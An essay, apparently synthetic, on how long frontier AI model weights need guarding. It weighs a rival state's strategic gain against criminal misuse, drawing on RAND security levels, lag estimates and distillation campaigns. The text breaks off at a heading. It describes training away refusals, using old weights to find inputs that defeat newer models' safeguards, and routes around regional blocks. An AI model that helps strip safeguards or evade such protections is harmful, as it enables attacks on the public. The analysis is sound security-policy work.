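# How long frontier AI model weights need protection: strategic advantage and misuse compared

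## Model weights and the two reasons to guard them

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which can number a trillion or more. Training adjusts the weights until the model writes, reasons or programs well, and the finished weights hold the resulting abilities. Anyone who has them, suitable chips and a program to run them has the model.

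Developers guard the weights of frontier models partly for commercial reasons. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models at a given date. Governments and security researchers want the weights protected for two further reasons: to keep rival states from gaining ground in AI, and to keep criminals and terrorists from using a capable model to cause mass harm.

### A copied file is a working model

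Stealing weights is attractive largely because it saves the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model. Besides the weights, according to RAND, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how the program uses the weights. It may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights.

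A thief also avoids the developer's controls. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), hostile actors with the weights could run the model themselves, without the company's supervision and without some of its safety mechanisms. They could also train the model further, for instance to stop it refusing harmful requests.

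Most developers have more than one copy of the weights to protect. They save the weights at intervals during training and often afterwards, and each saved copy, or checkpoint, is a usable version of the model as it was at that point. Other copies are on the machines that serve customers, on research systems, and sometimes with outside organisations that run the model on their own premises. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the routes an attacker can take, and warns that strong protection elsewhere does not make up for them.

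Some developers publish the weights of their models, which lets anyone download, run and modify them. These open-weight models are useful to researchers and businesses, but their release cannot be reversed. The same is true of stolen weights, because the owner cannot find every copy or switch it off. The owner may not notice the theft, since copying leaves the original in place. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites reports on a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

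Theft and publication differ in reach. A spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas a published model is available to everyone at once. But the developer cannot control where a stolen copy goes next. A developer can therefore stop protecting a model at any time but cannot resume protection afterwards, which makes stopping too early a worse kind of mistake than stopping too late.

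Weights are easier to protect than most of what an AI company knows. Ideas about how to design and train models spread through documents, code and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation can convey some of them. Weights are a single, very large digital object. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes, and at a capped rate of ten megabits per second, copying them out of a data centre would take more than 18 days, which gives a security team time to notice. Few people need the file itself because, as Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, almost all uses of a model, including most research inside the companies, work through an interface that never hands over the weights. Attackers can still copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation.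 Brundage expects that in some cases this will not be enough and they will still want the weights.

### Two goals and two rankings

The first goal is to keep a rival state from gaining a lead or erasing one. Suppose a model can find weaknesses in the encryption that protects banking and government messages. This is close to the actual situation. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned on December 2, 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a significant threat to cryptographic systems. A foreign intelligence service that obtained such a model could look for the same weaknesses and read traffic it had already collected. The strategic value of the weights is what the service would gain relative to the model's owner. That depends on how good the service's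 own models are, and it would gain little if they could already make the same discoveries.

The second goal is to keep a dangerous capability from people who would use it for attacks. For example, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. An extortion gang with those weights could attack hospitals or water utilities that it lacks the skill to attack today. The misuse hazard of the weights is the expected harm from such users. It depends on what the model can do and how well the targets are defended, not on whether the model is still the best in the world.

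Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ranked the two worries in a statement the company published in July 2026, during an argument over Chinese open-weight models. His primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States does and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. His secondary concern is that powerful models could be used in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or may have serious alignment problems, meaning they may not behave as their makers intend.

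To prevent authoritarian governments from gaining a strategic advantage, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of their hands and stop large-scale distillation. His main remedy for misuse is mandatory safety testing before release, for open and closed models alike. In his view, open release is irrelevant to the first concern, because the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Open release matters a good deal for misuse, because a developer can hardly monitor a published model and can never withdraw it. The statement is about policy towards China and does not set out how long to guard any particular weights, so applying its ranking of the two concerns to weight security is an inference. It does show that someone can hold both concerns and treat them as separate problems.

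Others weigh the two reasons differently. When OpenAI tightened its research security in August 2026, its starting point was the danger of the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a threshold based on what a model can do, regardless of who else can do it. Amodei sees the American lead as a reason to restrict what China can obtain. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta shares the worry about the lead but sees it as a reason to release models sooner. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* quotes his argument that delaying releases by even a month "may cede America's lead".

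### RAND's five levels

How much protection a set of weights needs depends on who wants to steal it. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, identified 38 attack methods, and sorted attackers into five numbered classes by skill and resources. Each security level (SL1 to SL5) is the protection needed against the class with the same number, and includes everything required at the levels below it.

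| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying harder, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
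| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output, chips that protect weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority a state places on stealing the weights. The top cyber powers can mount SL4 operations more than a hundred times a year, but they reserve SL5 operations for a handful of priorities. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts broadly agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the upper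 ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The security levels correspond roughly to the two goals. SL3 is aimed at criminals and terrorists, and SL4 and SL5 at rival states. But a state that steals a model may also use it for cyberattacks, pass it on, or have it stolen in turn. A developer worried only about misuse therefore has some reason to go beyond SL3, though less reason than a developer worried about Chinese intelligence.

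### Where the leading developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews place both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to Faisal, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating describes the companies, not any particular model. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully" at level 3 and well below the level needed against a capable state attacker.

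Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair point about precision, but Anthropic's own description of its security is similar to RAND's. According to Faisal, the company's August risk report placed both sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them. On this evidence, the leading models' weights have reasonable protection against outside criminals, somewhat less against skilled insiders, and little that would reliably stop a determined state.

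States have the means to try to steal model weights. Hackers with ties to China are suspected of using an AI-powered tool to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to a New York Times report summarised by AsiaOne (*China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). AI companies have responded to the threat of state espionage partly by recruiting from the intelligence services (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

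### What high security costs

The obvious response to the December report is to move up to level 4 or 5. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen lists what this would involve: isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving employees less access. All of this could slow model development.

Protecting weights takes money for security staff, guards and equipment, and the highest level of security means rethinking how companies build data centres, which may take years. But Brundage argues that the main drawback is slower research. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute to work that needs them, and if a company divides its knowledge into compartments, fewer people look at each problem. Staff resent even routine measures such as a company phone, let alone a ban on bringing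 electronics to the office, and they can leave for a competitor. A measure that slowed research by half would be untenable for a company only months ahead of its closest rival. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that at most a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of the burden SL4 would impose. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and with growing evidence that Astra was dangerous, OpenAI put stricter isolation and monitoring on its research systems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Monitoring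 alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The comparison with SL4 is inexact because most of these measures were meant to contain the models rather than keep thieves out, though network isolation and restricted privileges serve both purposes.

Competition makes the burden of protecting weights harder to bear. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has said that stopping states from stealing weights would take "extreme" measures that seem incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI quickly. Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026 partly for this reason. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the company's argument that some commitments, including a high RAND security level, make sense only if other developers match them.

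Brundage expects shared research and better-designed interfaces to reduce these burdens, much as single sign-on made logging in both safer and easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data center for running models that builders could start constructing with proven technology. The design still requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

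Keeping a model at a high security level such as SL5 takes staff, computing power and research time away from other work, possibly from guarding a newer and more dangerous model. A developer therefore has to decide how long each model needs that protection. This depends on how long a rival state would still gain from stealing the weights, and how long criminals or terrorists could still use them to do harm they could not otherwise do. The two periods may differ greatly, because rivals catch up while a dangerous ability can stay dangerous for years. They also call for protection against different attackers.

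## Why the strategic value of stolen weights falls with age

A rival state can run a stolen model, use it to speed up its own AI research, train other models on its outputs, and study its design. How long each use stays valuable depends mainly on how soon the rival has an equally good model of its own.

Running the model brings the earliest benefit because, as RAND notes, it takes no new research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from spring 2025, argues that China's military would probably use stolen American models, and that its hackers could use them to write malware that evades detection or to find unknown software flaws. This advantage ends when the rival's own models do the job equally well. Some results last longer, since the rival can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it and can keep any messages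 it has decrypted.

Stolen weights also stop helping a rival's AI research once the rival's own models are equally good assistants, but the rival keeps whatever progress it has made by then.

A stolen model is useful for distillation only while it is better than the models trained on its outputs. A thief can generate as many outputs as its chips allow. The Cipher Brief expects Chinese developers to distill a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its own R1 model, and so get around American limits on chip exports. Part of this value disappears when the owner releases the model, because the rival can then collect outputs through the owner's service.

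Design knowledge can lose its value most slowly, since a good idea may improve several generations of models.

### Shelf life and a simple model

RAND uses the term "shelf life" for how long an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of know-how for building AI, gives its holder an advantage over others. Shelf life depends on whether the insight stays relevant or something better replaces it, and on how long others take to discover it independently. The advantage can last from weeks to years.

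Both parts apply to weights. Newer models supersede older ones, and a rival "rediscovers" a model when it trains an equally capable one, even if the weights themselves are different. The second part matters more for a state that is behind, because a model its owner has already replaced is still worth stealing if it is better than any the state has.

Simple arithmetic shows how fast the value falls. Suppose a rival trails by *L* months, so that it matches each new model *L* months after the owner first had it. The rival steals weights that are *a* months old and needs *d* months to put them to use, for instance to set up chips and software and to train away refusals. By then the model is *a* + *d* months old. Without the theft, the rival would have matched it at age *L*. The theft therefore gives it the capability early by at most

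*L* − *a* − *d* months,

and gains it nothing if the result is zero or less.

Suppose a rival trails by seven months and needs one month to get a stolen model running. If it steals the weights when they are two months old, it gains 7 − 2 − 1 = 4 months and is then three months behind. If it steals them when they are six months old, it gains nothing, because its own equivalent will be ready by the time the stolen model works. Until then, each month of protection reduces the rival's gain by one month.

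The formula gives a maximum because a thief may lack the chips to use the model fully. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its own Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. An intelligence service has far fewer users, so a shortage of chips would limit commercial and research use of a stolen model more than it would limit espionage.

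### How far behind the rival is

Estimates of *L* for 2026 range from about two to eight months. Some compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

The research organisation Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. If it must have the higher score, the gap grows to six months. The gap can also be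 estimated from the average difference in index scores, which was 8 points. Epoch AI has measured the frontier rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to about seven months of progress.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and a simpler method. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and other major open-weight models in the comparison were 71 to 175 days behind at release. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Any lag measured this way grows each day and drops when a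 better open-weight model is released.

Direct comparisons of American and Chinese models give longer lags. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, when it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimated each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together, assuming that a model's chance of success on a task depends on the difference between the two. It then fitted trend lines through the leading models of each country and measured the time between the lines.

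DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide to what a model can do for a state.

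According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index concludes that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. But models a few points apart on a benchmark can still be months apart in development. A model can also be further behind in a particular skill than it is overall. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the leading American models at cyberattacks.

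The answer depends heavily on which lag is used. The table applies the formula to five of these measurements, assuming it takes one month to put the weights to use.

| Measured lag | *L* in months | Gain from theft at age 0 | At age 2 | At age 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-weight average, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
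| Chinese average, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Longest Chinese lag, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 14 | 13 | 11 | 7 |

If a developer assumes its rival is three months behind when the gap is actually eight, it will relax security while stealing the weights would still save the rival several months of development. Stolen weights cannot be recovered, so the longer estimates are safer to plan around, at least until someone repeats CAISI's tests on the newest Chinese models.

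### The lead that public models do not show

All these figures compare models that the public can use. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The public gap is simple to correct if the release delays are known. If the owner keeps each model for *h* months before releasing it and the rival keeps its own for *k* months, the owner's real lead is the public gap plus *h* minus *k*. For example, if the public gap is three months, the owner waits four months and the rival waits one, the real lead is six months.

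The rival's delay matters too. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's paid service by October 23, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before its weights became public. Counted from that day, it was 52 days behind instead of 64. The Chinese government may also be able to use Chinese companies' models before customers do. The gap between public releases therefore understates the American lead only if American developers hold their models back for longer than Chinese developers do. It is almost no use for measuring the lead of a model that its owner never releases.

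The *a* in the formula counts from the day the owner first had the model, so a model held back for four months is already four months old when it is released. If a rival is seven months behind and setup takes one month, a thief who steals the model at release gains only two months, down from six on the day the owner first had it.

### Distillation

Rivals can also catch up without stealing weights. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since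 at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They got around regional blocks through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. They also collected the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training.

The agencies conclude that distillation significantly shortens the time these companies need to develop a model. For example, they report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5 was released about June 9, 2026, by Raschka's figures, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July, so data from the American model went into a Chinese product in little more than five weeks. But the copying was far from complete, since by Raschka's measure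 Kimi K3 only matched closed models from about three months earlier.

Distillation reduces *L* in the formula. If a rival would trail by ten months without it and trails by seven with it, weights stolen at age two months gain the thief four months instead of seven. If American companies block distillation, their lead grows and their weights stay worth stealing for longer. A developer that improves its defences against distillation may therefore need to protect its weights for longer.

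Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it the core of these companies' development. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports Moonshot's reply that Kimi K3 improved mainly because of the company's own architecture. It adds that Moonshot improved the model again, with K3.1 Pro, after American companies had tightened their defences. Raschka's figures give this some support, since the gap at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot may have trained the newer model on data it had collected earlier. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates their releases to August and September 2025. The advisory is good evidence that large-scale distillation took place, but weaker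 evidence that Chinese companies would fall far behind without it.

### Why unreleased models are the main prize

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. To get at an unreleased model, a rival has to steal it, or wait.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a released model is worth little to a thief. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to it, because OpenAI has more chips and lower costs. The weights also reveal few of the methods used to build the model. Other governments might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but Banerjee doubts that it would be worth much to them if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be worth more to steal, and gives the example of a future internal OpenAI model that makes research five times as fast. A state that stole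 it could speed up its own research by the same factor and might overtake the leader.

Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, but The Cipher Brief reaches much the same conclusion from a national security perspective. It considers future releases still in testing and specialised models for AI research the most valuable targets.

A stolen model that accelerates research is worth more than its months of use suggest. Let *W* be the window given by *L* − *a* − *d*, and suppose the model makes the rival's research *m* times as fast. During the window, the rival gains (*m* − 1) × *W* extra months of progress at its old pace. With a window of four months and Banerjee's factor of five, that is 16 months. The rival keeps this progress after the stolen model becomes obsolete. But as with other models, a theft that comes too late leaves no window, and the rival gains nothing however large *m*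 is. Research-accelerating models therefore need the strongest protection early.

Banerjee slightly overstates the case against stealing released models. An intelligence service can hardly send its list of targets to an American company's servers, but with stolen weights it can work in secret and without the model refusing requests. A released model is therefore still worth stealing while the strategic advantage lasts, though it is worth less than an unreleased one.

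### What a month of lead is worth

AI already speeds up AI research, though by much less than a factor of five. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

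Outsiders cannot fully check these numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. That evidence may not carry over to messier work.

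If the estimates are right, AI alone speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. A rival with no comparable AI that used a stolen model with the same effect for four months would gain about three extra months of progress. A real rival would probably gain less, because its own models already help its researchers and it may be short of chips. Losing three months of a seven-month lead would be serious, but the rival would still be behind.

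Faster progress also makes each month of lead more valuable. If models improve twice as fast, a theft that puts a rival four months ahead of schedule gives it as much extra capability as an eight-month gain did before.

Whether faster progress makes weights lose their strategic value sooner depends on who speeds up. Suppose a rival is seven months behind. If both sides double their pace, the rival needs only three and a half months to match the owner's current model, so the weights lose their strategic value in half the time. If only the owner doubles its pace, the rival still needs seven months to match the current model and longer for each one after it. A model that the owner finishes six months later would be 13 months ahead. The outcome will probably be somewhere in between, partly because distillation passes some of the owner's gains on to the rival. A protection period based on last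 year's lag could therefore be too short or too long. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, so developers would need to measure the lag again with each new generation of models.

### What may not lose its value

The formula assumes that the value of stolen weights comes only from what the model can do. Three other things in the file might stay valuable after the rival has caught up.

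The first is knowledge of the model's design. RAND notes that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model, and a good innovation can help with every model a rival trains afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A state that had obtained it before publication would have had an advantage that compounded with each generation of models. But that method is a training technique, and Banerjee expects a thief to learn little from the weights beyond the architecture. A rival that already designs competitive architectures, as Moonshot says it does, has less to learn from an American one. A design that nobody else has found could still justify protecting a model after its capabilities have become ordinary.

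Sensitive data in the weights can stay valuable for longer. A model can memorise parts of its training text, and Banerjee raises the possibility that if a company trained one on its internal documents, a thief could extract trade secrets by prompting it. One reader of the post doubted that today's frontier models have such material in their training data. If they do, a rival's own progress in AI does not reduce the risk. A password becomes worthless when the company changes it, but an unpublished research method keeps its value until someone else discovers it or finds a better one. The developer is well placed to judge this risk because it knows which documents it used.

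Old weights might also help an attacker find weaknesses in newer models. Someone who has the weights can privately test millions of inputs and see how the model processes each one. If the developer built its next model from the old one, or trained both on much the same data, some inputs that defeat the old model's safeguards may also defeat the new one's. A state could use those inputs to get forbidden help from the newer model or to manipulate systems that rely on it. The size of this effect is uncertain, and it should shrink as the developer changes its architecture, data and safety training. The effect also depends on how closely the models are related, so an old model could be more useful to an attacker than a newer one if only the old one was used to build models still in service.

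## Why the misuse hazard of old weights can last or grow

Stolen weights lose most of their strategic value to a rival state once it has an equally good model of its own, but they remain just as useful to someone who wants to shut down a hospital or start an epidemic. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the best model at the time, so it moves as models improve. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox at home. A model that reaches that level in 2026 will still have that ability in 2031, however far it has fallen behind the newest models.

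*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's position to a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular attacker can cause a particular harm. The rungs are money, skill, equipment and materials, and AI can supply some that the attacker lacks. Newer models elsewhere do not take that help away. Better defences can raise the gate, making the harm harder to cause, but they take time to build.

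### What the hazard consists of

The yearly misuse hazard of a set of weights is roughly the product of four factors:

*H* = *N* × *q* × *p* × *D*

*N* is the number of people able to obtain and run the model, and *q* is the share of them who attempt an attack in a given year. The model adds *p* to an attempt's chance of success, and a successful attack causes average damage *D*.

Suppose 10,000 people can run a model, each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a biological attack in a given year, the model adds 10 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10 million people. The model then adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a successful attack, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the number of people able to run it later triples and the added chance of success rises to 15 points, the added expected deaths rise to 45,000 a year.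 The model's age matters only through its effect on these four factors.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a similar breakdown for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Because a criminal group can attack many times a year, they counted attackers and attempts per attacker separately. They modelled nine kinds of attack, combining estimates from human experts with estimates from language models simulating experts. In seven of the nine, the AI of the time raised the expected damage, and all four factors contributed. The human experts disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

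For biology, the largest uncertainty may be how many people a model could enable to carry out an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that among people worldwide with enough money to buy the equipment, about 150,000 have a doctorate in laboratory biology and about 20 million have a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject. If AI enabled another 10% of the second group to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the number of people able to carry out the work would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. A model that greatly helps graduates may therefore add more hazard than one that slightly helps experts.

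### Old weights become cheaper to run

A thief needs enough chips to run a stolen model, and their cost limits *N*. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year.

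Most of that fall does not help someone running an old model. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data, distillation and more efficient model designs. Those improvements mostly arrive in new models. Only cheaper hardware clearly lowers the cost of running an unchanged model, by about 30% a year. At that rate, running the same weights costs half as much after two years and about a sixth as much after five. Better software for running models could lower the cost further.

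Consumer hardware shows the same difference. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier, although developers may have tuned such small models to the tests. In an AI Engineer (2026) conference talk, Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 one such card, with 32 gigabytes of memory, would run a model that matches GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026. Both comparisons are between newer, smaller models and older, larger ones. In another AI Engineer transcript, a speaker describes a card that once ran Llama 2 and now runs a model with 27 billion weights, and rates that model above a Llama 3 model 15 times its size.

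The old file stays large. Holding a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take 63 of these cards, which would cost more than $150,000. Compressing each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, reduces this to 16 cards and $40,000. If memory became 30% cheaper every year, which is far from certain, the memory capacity of those 16 cards would cost about $7,000 after five years. An attacker can also rent chips by the hour, so the purchase price overstates the barrier.

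Some attacks already cost little. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Cheaper hardware matters more for attacks that need a very large model running for a long time. Attacks that use the newest models may start out this expensive, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Such a model could be too expensive for most criminals to run when it is stolen but affordable several years later.

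When anyone can download a newer, smaller model that is equally dangerous, the old weights add less to what attackers already have.

### Later tools and training make old weights more capable

People can also improve a model after its developer has finished with it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of doing this, including further training, access to tools such as a web browser, better prompts, and programs that coordinate several copies of a model. It compares them by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For most of the techniques, the estimate was more than five times as much, and for some more than 20 times. The further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

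Researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and it then outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. But the gains from techniques like this were often confined to particular tasks, and some techniques made a model 100 or even 200 times as expensive to run. Developers now build many of these methods into their models before release, so a thief in 2026 would gain less from applying them again, and the lasting risk comes from techniques that nobody has invented yet.

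More recent results suggest that old weights can still be improved. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a version trained further on outputs from its own R1 model, which scored 62% according to Epoch AI's data. This was slightly above the 60% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading closed model from October 2024. Training on the outputs of a better model had given the old weights several months of progress. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports roughly doubling the accuracy of a model with four billion weights on a fresh exam by training it on problems that the model itself had proposed and a program had checked. A small model may have more room to improve than a large one, so the same method might do less for a stolen frontier model.

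The third factor in the formula, the added chance of success, can therefore rise after the theft. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Developers cannot rule this out through safety testing, because they can only test a model with the tools and methods available at the time. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the capability level currently considered dangerous. For weight security, this means treating a model just short of a dangerous threshold as if it had crossed it.

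### Why refusal training gives little protection

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes how a model responds but leaves much of the knowledge and skill in the weights. A thief can therefore reverse it by training the model further, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

Some stolen copies would not need even this step, because developers and researchers also use helpful-only models, which follow instructions but have had no training to refuse harmful ones.

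Removing dangerous knowledge from a model works somewhat better than teaching it to refuse. In the 2025 post *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that leaving virology data out of training, or making the model unlearn it afterwards, might cut the risk from an open-weight model to a half or a third. A would-be terrorist could restore the knowledge by training the model on the missing data, but that takes extra work and may not work as well.

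Expert forecasts give an idea of how much depends on safeguards that only the company can operate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models closed and protected them against attempts to get around safeguards, and if sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. The screening would still work after a theft, but the company's safeguards would not apply to the stolen copy.

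### An estimate of the deaths

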